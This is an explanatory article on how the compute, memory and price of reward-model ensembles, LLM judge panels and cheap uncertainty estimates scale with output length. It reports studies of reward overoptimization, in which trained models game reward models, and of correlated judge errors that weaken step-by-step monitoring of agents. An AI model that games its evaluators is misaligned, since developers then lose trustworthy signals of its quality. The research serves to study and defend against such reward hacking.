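# How the cost of reward ensembles and uncertainty estimation grows with output size

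## What several evaluators measure, and how their cost is counted

AI developers produce far more model output than people can grade, so they use other models for most of the grading. A reward model is trained on preference data (records of which of two answers a person liked better) to score outputs. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to assess another model's output, often after writing out some reasoning. Developers use these scores and assessments to train models further, pick the best of several candidate answers, and flag output that needs a closer look.

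Any single evaluator can be wrong, and its score doesn't show when it is. Developers therefore often use an ensemble, in which several evaluators score the same output, and treat disagreement among the scores as a sign of uncertainty. For a chatbot's answer of a few hundred words, the extra evaluators use very little compute. But models now also produce long reports, video and agent trajectories, which are the full records of an agent's run, including its reasoning, actions, tool results and screenshots. For these outputs, the compute each extra evaluator needs depends on the length of the output, and even more on how the evaluators read it.

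### Scores and written verdicts

The training of a reward model starts from comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt x with two responses, y and y′, and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by paired comparison, links such choices to scores. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, gives it in the usual form:

p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

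Here r is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean a probability of one half, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the loss. Two ensemble members can therefore agree on every ranking but give scores ten points apart, which looks like disagreement. To prevent this, the training recipe in *RewardUQ* includes a term that keeps each member's scores centred around zero.

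Most reward models are language models in which the head, the small final part of the network, has been replaced. The backbone, the large shared body of the network, turns the text into a vector of features, and the new head turns those features into a score. An LLM judge keeps the usual head and writes text. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), such judges are the most common kind of "generative" reward model, in which software extracts the score from the text. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how judges came to write so much. Developers began with clever prompts, moved on to fine-tuning, and lately use reinforcement learning to get critiques and chains of reasoning before the verdict. A judge panel is a group of judges whose verdicts a developer combines.

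Evaluators give better verdicts when they write out their reasoning first, but they are much slower. *RLBFF* (2025), which trained both scalar reward models and reasoning models, reports that a scalar model uses as much inference compute as generating one token, and that the reasoning models were roughly 100 times slower.

### Why disagreement serves as a warning

A reward model approximates human judgment, and training strongly optimizes another model for its score. If the reward model overrates long, confident answers, training will produce more of them, and the score will keep rising while real quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats it as a special case of reward hacking, which covers any high score a model gets in a way the designers did not want, such as by tampering with a test.

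Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, so that they could measure real quality as well as the score. Quality first rose with the square root of the distance between the trained model and its starting point, then stalled or fell beyond some distance. More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, B), where M is the number of comparisons and B is the distance the developer allows. By that rule, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter. Finding out where the reward model cannot be trusted, and keeping the trained model away from there,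 would take fewer resources if it works.

This requires some care about what "uncertain" means. People differ about which of two answers is better, or choose carelessly, and no further data will remove that noise (statisticians call it aleatoric uncertainty). Epistemic uncertainty comes from the evaluator's limited training data, and more data could reduce it. For a preference Y and an evaluator with parameters θ, the standard split is

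Var(Y) = Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) + E_θ(Var(Y | θ))

with the epistemic part on the left of the plus sign and the noise on the right. Take two reward models that both put the chance of a person preferring answer A at 50%. The total variance is 0.25, and all of it is noise, because the models agree that the choice is a coin toss. Now let one say 90% and the other 10%. The average is still 50% and the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it now comes from the gap between the models. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption the coin toss absorbs all the noise, so whatever uncertainty remains in the reward itself is epistemic, as *RewardUQ* points out.

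A single reward model cannot supply that gap, because it gives one number without an error bar. Models that start from different random seeds, or learn from different samples of the data, tend to agree where the data determine the score and to disagree where they must extrapolate. An answer that exploits one member's mistake may therefore still score low with the others. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual ways to combine the members' scores into a single training signal. Suppose eight of ten members score an answer at 1 and two score it at −1. The mean is 0.6, with no penalty for disagreement, while the minimum is −1, because it depends only on the lowest score. Subtracting half the sample variance from the mean gives about 0.24, so the answer still earns a positive reward, but much less than one that all ten members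 score at 1.

Two limits of ensembles directly affect their cost. First, a small ensemble gives an imprecise measure of disagreement among its members. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of the variance at about 71% for five members. By the same formula, √(2/(k−1)) for k members, a developer would need 17 members to halve that error. Second, agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because members trained on the same data can learn the same bad habit. Experiments on how much full ensembles reduce overoptimization in practice have given mixed results.

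### The cost of one evaluator

Take an evaluator with N parameters, L layers and width d, the length of the vector that represents each token (a word or a piece of one) inside the network. To read T tokens it needs about

2NT + 2LdT² operations.

The parameter term is 2NT because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a coding model, derives the attention term, which comes from relating tokens to each other. In every layer, the network compares each token with the others and then mixes their contents according to the result. Each of these two steps is a matrix multiplication that takes 2dT² operations, for a total of 4dT². Causal attention, the standard kind in language models, relates each token only to those before it, so half of that work is unnecessary and 2dT² operations remain per layer. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had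 already given the same count per token in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) reach it for reward models in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, with an extra 2d operations for the head.

The two terms are equal when T = N/(Ld). For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, that is about 61,000 tokens. At 500 tokens, attention adds less than 1% to the compute. At 200,000 tokens, it makes up about 77% of the total, and reading the text takes about 1,700 times as much compute as reading the 500-token text, though it is only 400 times as long. A typical chat answer is about a hundred times too short for the quadratic growth of attention to matter.

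*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, states that attention dominates the computation once the sequence length exceeds eight times the model's width. That rule counts full attention. With the causal saving, the threshold becomes sixteen times the width, or about 65,000 tokens for a width of 4,096, which is close to the figure above. The threshold grows in proportion to the width because the parameters in a layer grow with the square of the width, so a large judge reaches it at a longer sequence length than a small one.

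Newer designs change both terms. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them, so its compute depends on the active parameters, but its memory must hold all of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. With ordinary attention, the crossing point would come earlier, because N in the formula is now the active count. But this model also reduces its attention compute. Some layers compress the stored record of earlier tokens and read only a selection of the compressed entries, while others compress it more heavily and read all of it. At a context of one million tokens, the model needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache memory that its predecessor needed. The 2LdT² term therefore considerably overestimates the attention compute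 of a judge with this design.

### Compute, memory and delay for several

A full ensemble of k equal members takes k(2NT + 2LdT²) operations and needs k sets of weights. If k small heads share one backbone, the backbone processes the text once and only the heads' computation is repeated. A linear head on the 8-billion-parameter model takes 8,192 operations, while processing a 500-token answer takes 8 trillion. Even heads with a few layers of their own add little computation, and because they work on the backbone's finished features, the amount does not grow with the length of the text.

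An intermediate design uses low-rank adapters, small sets of trainable weights that modify every layer of a frozen model. An ensemble of adapters needs only one copy of the large model in memory, but it saves little compute because each adapter changes the features from the early layers on and so needs its own pass over the text.

Compute, memory and delay therefore need not rise together, and a figure for one is a poor guide to the others. Five separate 8-billion-parameter models at two bytes per parameter take up 80 gigabytes before processing any text. A judge that generates text also needs memory for a KV cache, which stores two vectors per layer, a key and a value, for every token it has read, so that it need not process the text again for each new token. By the formula in How To Scale Your Model, a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 needs about 262 kilobytes per token at 8-bit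 precision. That comes to 52 gigabytes for 200,000 tokens, over three times the size of its weights. Many models share keys and values between attention heads, which shrinks the cache. A reward model that reads the text once and outputs a number can discard most of the cache as it goes.

Delay depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. Besta and colleagues distinguish the total work of a computation from its depth, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. Reading a finished text has little depth because the hardware processes all the tokens together. Ensemble members on separate devices can also run in parallel, so the ensemble takes as long as its slowest member, but on one shared device their times add up. Writing has much more depth because each token of a judge's reasoning has to wait for the one before it, however much hardware is available. Five reward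 models running in parallel may well finish before a single judge has written its first paragraph.

Work and delay also differ in training runs. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its verdicts had used 89,912 seconds of judging time by the point where a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model had used 8,390, a factor of 10.7. Using the probe sped up the whole run by a smaller factor, because the judge's calls ran in parallel and the rest of the training loop took as long as before.

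### One answer, one trajectory, and the price of re-reading

Five evaluators that each read a 500-token answer read 2,500 tokens in total. An agent that takes 200 steps of 1,000 tokens each produces a trajectory of 200,000 tokens. Three judges would read 600,000 tokens in total if each read the finished trajectory once.

A developer who wants to catch a harmful action before it takes effect needs a verdict at every step, not just at the end. Each judge needs the history to make sense of the latest step. If it re-reads the whole history each time, it reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and so on up to 200,000 at the last. The total is 1,000 × (200 × 201)/2 = 20.1 million tokens per judge, or 60.3 million for three, about a hundred times what they would read if they judged the same trajectory once at the end.

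Prefix caching removes most of this waste. With causal attention, a token's keys and values don't depend on the text after it, so they stay valid when more text is added. If a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored vectors and process only the new text. This eliminates all the repeated arithmetic, because each step's tokens pass through the network and attend to the history only once, as in a single read from start to finish.

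Customers still pay for the reuse. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens of ordinary input, $5 per million written to the cache, $0.20 per million read from it, and $20 per million of output. The table applies these prices to the example, counting only input, and also gives the number of operations for 8-billion-parameter judges with ordinary causal attention.

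| Check | Tokens of input | Operations (8-billion-parameter evaluators) | Price at Opus 5.5 rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five evaluators, one 500-token answer | 2,500 | 4 × 10¹³ | $0.01 |
| Three judges, trajectory read once | 600,000 | 4.1 × 10¹⁶ | $2.40 |
| Three judges, history re-read at every step | 60.3 million | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | $241.20 |
| The same with prefix caching | 60.3 million, of which 59.7 million from the cache | 4.1 × 10¹⁶ | $14.94 |

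Caching cuts the price of step-by-step judging by 94%, to about six times the price of a single read. Cached input for Opus 5.5 costs a twentieth of the standard price. *Silent and Costly* (2026), which reflects older prices, gives about a tenth as typical.

Measured savings tend to be smaller than this ideal case. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) ran more than 500 research-agent sessions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 10,000 tokens of instructions at the start of every prompt. The best caching strategy for each model cut costs by 41 to 80% and the time to the first token by 6 to 31%. Caching everything indiscriminately made one model almost 9% slower, probably because it took time to store tool results that would never be reused. Speed gains can be far larger when the prompt is long and stable. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, which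 dates from the Claude 3.5 period, reports that caching a 100,000-token book cut the wait for the first token of an answer from 11.5 seconds to 2.4.

The conditions for caching are strict, and some particularly affect panels of judges. The prompt must match the cached one exactly from the first token, so a new timestamp at the top or a summary that replaces the early history breaks the match. Different models cannot share stored vectors, so three different judges need three caches. By default, Anthropic keeps an entry for five minutes after its last use, so an agent that waits ten minutes for a test suite will lose it unless the developer has paid for the one-hour version. *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a manual page for the widely used inference engine vLLM, states that caching shortens the reading phase but does not speed up the generation of new tokens. If each of the three judges writes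 500 tokens of reasoning at each of the 200 steps, the output comes to 300,000 tokens and adds $6 to the bill.

### Absolute cost and cost relative to generation

An evaluation bill of $15 or $241 is hard to interpret without knowing what the output cost to generate. Longer outputs also take more compute to generate, and in theory generating a text takes exactly as much compute as reading it. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that each further token takes about 12d² + 2nd operations per layer, where n is the length of the text so far and a multiplication with its addition counts as one operation. Summed over the whole text, that gives the same total as the reading formula. Five evaluators of the generator's size and shape therefore use five times as much compute as the generation did, whether the output has 500 tokens or 200,000.

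Evaluators are often smaller than the model they assess. When five of the 8-billion-parameter evaluators read a 500-token answer from a 70-billion-parameter generator with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, they use 57% of the compute that went into writing it. For a 200,000-token answer, they use 85%. The evaluators' compute grows 1,700-fold between these lengths, but its ratio to the generator's compute grows only by half. The ratio rises only because smaller models reach the regime where compute grows with the square of length sooner. The delay the evaluators add, relative to the time spent writing the answer, shrinks with length because the generator writes tokens one by one and the evaluators read them all at once.

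The ratio rises steeply when evaluators do work that the generator did not have to do, most plainly when they re-read without a cache. An agent also sends its whole history back to the model at every step, so a judge's cost stays roughly in proportion to the agent's if the judge uses caching as well as the agent does. Otherwise, the judge's relative cost can be a hundred times higher. The effect of written reasoning depends on the length of the output being judged. A judge that writes 1,000 tokens about a 500-token answer processes three times as many tokens as one that only reads, and costs eleven times as much at Opus 5.5 prices. The same 1,000 tokens add little to the cost of reading a 200,000-token trajectory, unless the judge writes that many at every step. Some outputs also need processing before they can be judged. A video generator works in a compressed representation called a latent,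 which must be decoded first if the judge takes pixels as input.

Researchers and developers hold four views on how to spend compute on multiple evaluations. The first is that disagreement between evaluators is informative because they are independent, so developers should run separate evaluators that fail in different ways. The second is that a single backbone with several heads, or with a statistical estimate of its own uncertainty, gives most of the warning while processing the output only once. The third favors small substitutes, such as distillation, which trains a smaller or single model to reproduce the verdicts of a larger model or an ensemble, and activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations while it runs. The fourth keeps the compute-intensive judges but puts them at the end of a cascade, a sequence of checks in which a lighter check decides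 which cases go further. Total compute then depends largely on the lighter check's false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags.

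## The case for several independent evaluators

Suppose a bad answer has a 10% chance of fooling any one reward model. If five reward models make their mistakes independently, the chance that it fools all five is one in 100,000. Using five models would then cut the risk ten-thousandfold for only five times the scoring compute. The actual reduction depends on how independent the mistakes are.

Another reason to use full, separately trained evaluators is that several heads on a shared backbone can all make the same mistake. If the backbone's features don't distinguish a sound proof from a merely fluent one, every head that relies on those features will miss the difference, and the heads will agree with each other. Separately trained models might disagree in that case.

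### Ensembles in early preference learning

Ensembles have been part of deep reinforcement learning from human preferences since its early days. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people to choose between clips one to two seconds long. They trained several reward predictors, each on comparisons drawn at random with replacement (bootstrapping), then put the outputs on a common scale and averaged them. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show people, picking those on which the predictors disagreed most. They called this a "crude approximation" of how much an answer would teach the system, and on some tasks it made results worse. They wanted to save human attention, and the clips were short, so a few extra predictors required only modest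 extra computation.

The same idea did worse with language models. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, copied one pretrained model several times, gave each copy a new final layer, and fine-tuned every copy on its own random half of a set of human comparisons between summaries. They then chose 4,096 comparisons for labelling, each the one the copies disagreed on most out of 16 random candidates. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

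To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth, which let them measure the ensemble's error on each comparison. The rank correlation between the ensemble's uncertainty and its actual error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Squaring these correlations shows that the uncertainty explained about 6% of the variation in error with three members and 13% with 42. Fourteen times the compute therefore roughly doubled the share explained, but the signal remained weak. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model, and suggested that several smaller models, each pretrained separately, might work better.

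### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reported much better results when they used ensembles to steer a language model directly. For a prompt q, an answer a and k reward models R₁ to R_k, they compared the three rules introduced earlier:

- Mean: R̄(q, a) = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ(q, a)
- Worst case: minᵢ Rᵢ(q, a)
- Mean minus a multiple of the variance: R̄(q, a) − λ · (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ(q, a) − R̄(q, a))²

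Suppose four of five members score an answer at 3 and the fifth scores it at −2, while all five score a second answer at 1.5. The mean favors the first answer, by 2 to 1.5. The worst-case rule gives the first answer −2, and the variance rule gives it 0 with λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for selecting answers, so both rules favor the second, which still scores 1.5. With the mean, an answer can still win because a few members overrate it. The worst-case rule can prevent this if just one member scores the answer low, but it also rejects good answers that a single member underrates.

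The experiments used Gao and colleagues' gold-model design. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the language model 1.4 billion, and the reward models 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in the random starting values of the head and the order of the training data. Because human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues ran the tests with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped.

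In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With 44-million-parameter reward models and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy (the paper's abstract gives "up to 70%"). With noisy labels, taking the mean of the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, while the other two rules for combining scores avoided it.

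Overoptimization was harder to stop in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty (weight 0.01) for drifting from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as heavy, which reduced performance considerably. With noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. So training on the mean did push the language model towards answers on which the members disagreed. Going from four members to five made little difference.

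Coste and colleagues describe ensembles as relatively inexpensive because they need only several rounds of fine-tuning, not a larger pretrained model. That describes training, but the compute needed for scoring depends on the size of the members. Five 44-million-parameter models have 220 million parameters in total, about 16% of the language model's size, so they added little to the compute used to generate the answers. Five 1.3-billion-parameter models, which also beat a single model of that size, have 4.6 times as many parameters as the language model.

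Later work has found less support for the cautious rules. With real human preference data, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that the plain mean usually performed best or close to it, and that the minimum was generally worse. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, had five evaluators choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems, and none of the alternatives they tried reliably beat the mean. Their generator solved only 3% of the problems, so they could easily have missed small differences. A different use of the variance has worked better. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, held the language model closer to its starting point wherever ten reward models disagreed, and the risk of ending up worse than at the start fell from 29% to 5%. Disagreement is also still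 used as a training signal. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), one model searches for comparisons that expose disagreement in the ensemble, while training steers a second model away from answers on which the ensemble is easy to exploit.

### What the members have in common

Eisenstein's group at Google also tested whether starting from the same pretrained model makes ensembles too uniform. They pretrained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each of these models five times. That gave 25 reward models per task and size. On data like their training data, the 25 performed almost identically. At the largest size, they predicted human preferences between summaries with 71.4% accuracy and a standard deviation of under one point.

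The reward models' choices diverged when they had more options. When two of the largest each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% of the time if they didn't. A larger evaluator then compared the chosen summaries with ordinary output from the same language model. It preferred the summary chosen by a single reward model on 85.3% of prompts. This rose to 87.3% for five reward models that shared a pretraining run and 90.0% for five with separate pretraining runs.

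Both ensembles use the same compute to score an answer. Separate pretraining more than doubled the gain, but it requires five pretraining runs, which Eisenstein and colleagues acknowledge are expensive.

Even these ensembles failed to flag some bad habits, because every member rewarded them and so the members did not disagree. In reinforcement learning against the ensemble for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long, and models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries that left out numbers. Ensemble members tend to disagree about close comparisons near their training data. Reinforcement learning can move a model's outputs far from that data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

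### Why correlated errors put a floor under the risk

The variance of an average shows how much this matters. Let each of k evaluators have an error with variance s², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The average error has k variance terms and k(k − 1) covariance terms, each divided by k²:

Var(average error) = (1/k²) · [k·s² + k(k − 1)·ρ·s²] = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

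Only the second part shrinks as k grows. With ρ = 0.6, using five evaluators reduces the variance to 0.68 of a single evaluator's, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.6. The same relation gives an effective number of independent evaluators, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), which is 1.47 for five evaluators at ρ = 0.6 and cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 1.67.

Correlated errors also make disagreement less informative. If the evaluators use a common scale, their expected disagreement (the variance of the scores around their mean) is s²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k. In the example, this is 0.32s². The remaining 0.68s² is the error variance left after averaging, which disagreement cannot reveal. As ρ rises, the average becomes less accurate but the evaluators agree more, so a developer who relies on agreement will be most confident when the ensemble is least useful.

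Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the scores alone can separate an answer's true quality from an error that all the evaluators share. If the true quality were higher by some amount and every evaluator's error were lower by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same. The same scores could therefore come from a good answer or from one that every evaluator overrates. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a human label or a test that the answer must pass.

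They also calculate how the floor affects best-of-n selection. If the errors have roughly bell-shaped tails, the winning answer's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v·log n) on average, apart from any constant bias, where v is the variance of the evaluators' average error. This bound is the same for five independent evaluators choosing among about a million answers as for one evaluator choosing among 16. If the five evaluators' errors are correlated with ρ = 0.6, the million falls to 59.

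### Panels of judges from different model families

Using LLM judges from several companies avoids the cost of separate pretraining, because the companies have already paid for it. Verga and colleagues proposed panels of smaller models from different families in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), and these panels outperformed single large judges on six datasets. A panel of small judges can also use less compute than one large judge. Three judges with 8 billion parameters each need about a third of the compute of one 70-billion-parameter judge to read a short text.

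Kohli (2026) measured how independent such judges are in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that number to at most about 2.6, and five judges were enough to reach 90% of the 2.18. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

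The panel was barely more accurate than its best member on that dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and was less accurate on two similar ones, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli points out that this doesn't contradict Verga's group, because they compared panels with the average judge. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best can still gain from a panel. More elaborate voting schemes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step, which takes far more computation than a one-word verdict, raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

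The errors of newer and more accurate judges seem to overlap even more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Each judge was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Ten weaker judging set-ups, built from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of about 0.2 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

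Some of that overlap may come from the test rather than the judges. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the reference labels looks exactly like an error that all judges share, and that a few bad labels matter more when the judges make fewer mistakes. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 4% of pairs, independently of each other, and 4% of the labels are also wrong. Whenever a label is wrong and both judges are right, both judges are marked wrong, which raises the measured correlation between their errors to 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed their result, but they used the weaker judges, which were already wrong on more than a third of the pairs. Kohli's results are harder to explain by label noise, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent ones on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

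Whether adding a judge from a new model family helps depends on the task. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling e-commerce data, combines 21 judge configurations, whose errors have an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Together they are equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, and a new family adds more than a new prompt. The panel still outperformed every individual judge. In Kohli's panel, family made little difference, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company (0.42 against 0.40).

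Differences in ability had a larger effect on the judges' independence. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while the three leading judges from different companies reached 93.3% on their own. Weak judges contribute independent votes, but many of those votes are wrong. A low average correlation between judges also doesn't prove that their majority vote is reliable. In a simulation where a group of judges shared one weakness, the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0 while the majority's verdicts became less reliable.

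### What a further evaluator buys

The table shows how much of a single evaluator's error variance remains after averaging. A correlation of 0.2 is typical of the open-weight judges, 0.4 is typical of Kohli's panel, and 0.6 is close to the figure for the three leading judges.

| Evaluators (and multiple of scoring compute) | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
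| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

Adding a second evaluator reduces variance more than adding any later one. At a correlation of 0.6, the second removes 20% of the original variance, the third removes 7%, and the fifth removes 2%, though each takes as much compute as the first. Stopping early when the first evaluators agree can save some of that compute. In Afrin and Shihab's math test, going from one evaluator to five raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points. It did much more to reduce inflated scores, which is useful if the developer is mainly worried about overoptimization.

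A developer could also use the same compute for one larger evaluator. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues allow a rough comparison by parameter count. On summaries, five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models (3.85 billion parameters in total) had a win rate of 85.0%, and a single 3-billion-parameter model had 85.3%. Five 220-million-parameter models reached 72.1%, compared with 79.2% for one 770-million-parameter model. On dialogue, the five 770-million-parameter models had a higher win rate than the single 3-billion-parameter model, 79.2% to 77.9%. For average quality, then, a larger evaluator is usually at least as good a use of compute, if one is available. But a single evaluator gives no disagreement signal, and a developer who already uses the best available judge can't switch to a larger one.

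Longer outputs make each added evaluator more expensive, but the formula for its benefit stays the same. At a correlation of 0.56, a third judge raises the effective number of independent judges from 1.28 to 1.41. At the Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, having the third judge read a 500-token answer costs a fifth of a cent. Having it check a 200-step agent trajectory at every step costs about $5 even with caching, roughly 2,500 times as much for the same gain of 0.13. The correlation could differ on long outputs, since the judge studies measured it on short classification and comparison tasks. Kohli warns that it may not be the same for open-ended text or code review.

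Before adding a third judge to every long output, a developer would probably do better to pay people once to check a few hundred examples. Hossain and colleagues use about 100 trusted labels to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges share, and Kohli's estimates of the effective number of independent judges stabilize at about 200 items. With such a sample, a developer can identify the best single judge and a second judge that makes different mistakes. If the nine judges in Kohli's panel had a correlation of 0.20 instead of 0.39, they would be worth 3.5 independent judges instead of 2.2 for the same amount of scoring. At 0.39, the panel could not be worth more than 2.6 independent judges, however many judges were added.

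## The case for one shared model with cheap uncertainty estimates

If separate evaluators share most of their mistakes, a developer who runs five of them processes the output four extra times and learns little from it. The alternative is to process the output once and estimate the uncertainty from z, the feature vector that the backbone passes to the head (usually the features at the last token). Calculations on z alone take the same amount of compute at any output length, so this approach saves the most compute on long outputs. It works only if z contains enough information to tell when the score is unreliable.

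### Several heads on one vector

The simplest method attaches k linear heads to the backbone. Head i uses its weight vector wᵢ to compute a score rᵢ = wᵢ·z from the backbone's features z. The mean of the scores is the reward, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty estimate. The heads start from different random weights and train on the same comparisons. Training changes a linear head only along directions in which the features of the training answers differ, so the head keeps its random starting weights along all other directions. The heads therefore give similar scores to an answer with familiar features and more varied scores to one with unfamiliar features.

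*RewardUQ* uses 20 small neural networks (multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs) as heads and adds a loss term that keeps each one close to its starting weights, so that the heads stay different from each other. On a vector of 4,096 entries, the 20 heads take about 22 million operations, less than 0.2% of the operations an 8-billion-parameter backbone performs for a single token.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, put ten linear heads on Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. They first trained the whole model with one head, then froze the backbone and trained all ten heads. Each head has 2,048 weights, for a total of 20,480. The ensemble takes up 9.34 gigabytes of storage, compared with about 90 gigabytes for ten separate models. The first stage took 51 hours on four GPUs and the second took 7, or 58 hours in total, while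 ten full training runs would have taken about 510. The second stage ran for half as many steps, and each step was about 3.6 times as fast because the backbone was frozen.

The ten heads gave quite different scores on RewardBench. They scored answers on a scale from 1 to 20, and the variance of their scores for the preferred answer averaged between 4.2 and 5.6, depending on the category. The gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, which alone determines which answer wins, varied much less, with an average variance of 2.37 on chat questions and 0.09 on reasoning questions. On reasoning questions, then, nearly all the disagreement came from heads that scored both answers higher or lower than the other heads did.

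Because extra heads add very little computation, a developer can use enough of them to measure disagreement precisely. Banerjee and colleagues simulated the effect of this precision on a method that gives less weight to rewards with high variance. The chance of ending up worse than at the start was 0.8% with exact variances, 1.0% with variances estimated from 20 ensemble members, 2.3% with five members and 5.2% with three. It was 3.4% for a method that ignored uncertainty, so using estimates from three members was worse than using none. The simulated members made independent errors, however, whereas the errors of heads on one backbone are correlated.

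### A formula in place of an ensemble

For linear heads, the variance of the scores equals zᵀCz, where C is the covariance matrix of the heads' weights. A Bayesian linear head gets such a matrix directly, without training several heads. It has one weight vector θ, and it treats the true weights as uncertain, with a bell-shaped distribution around the best fit. The curvature of the training loss gives the width of that distribution, a technique known as the Laplace approximation. Where the loss rises steeply, the data determine the weights well. The curvature matrix is

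H = λI + Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected answers, w is largest for close comparisons, and λ reflects how strongly the method assumes small weights before it has any data. The score and its uncertainty are then

r = θᵀz and u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

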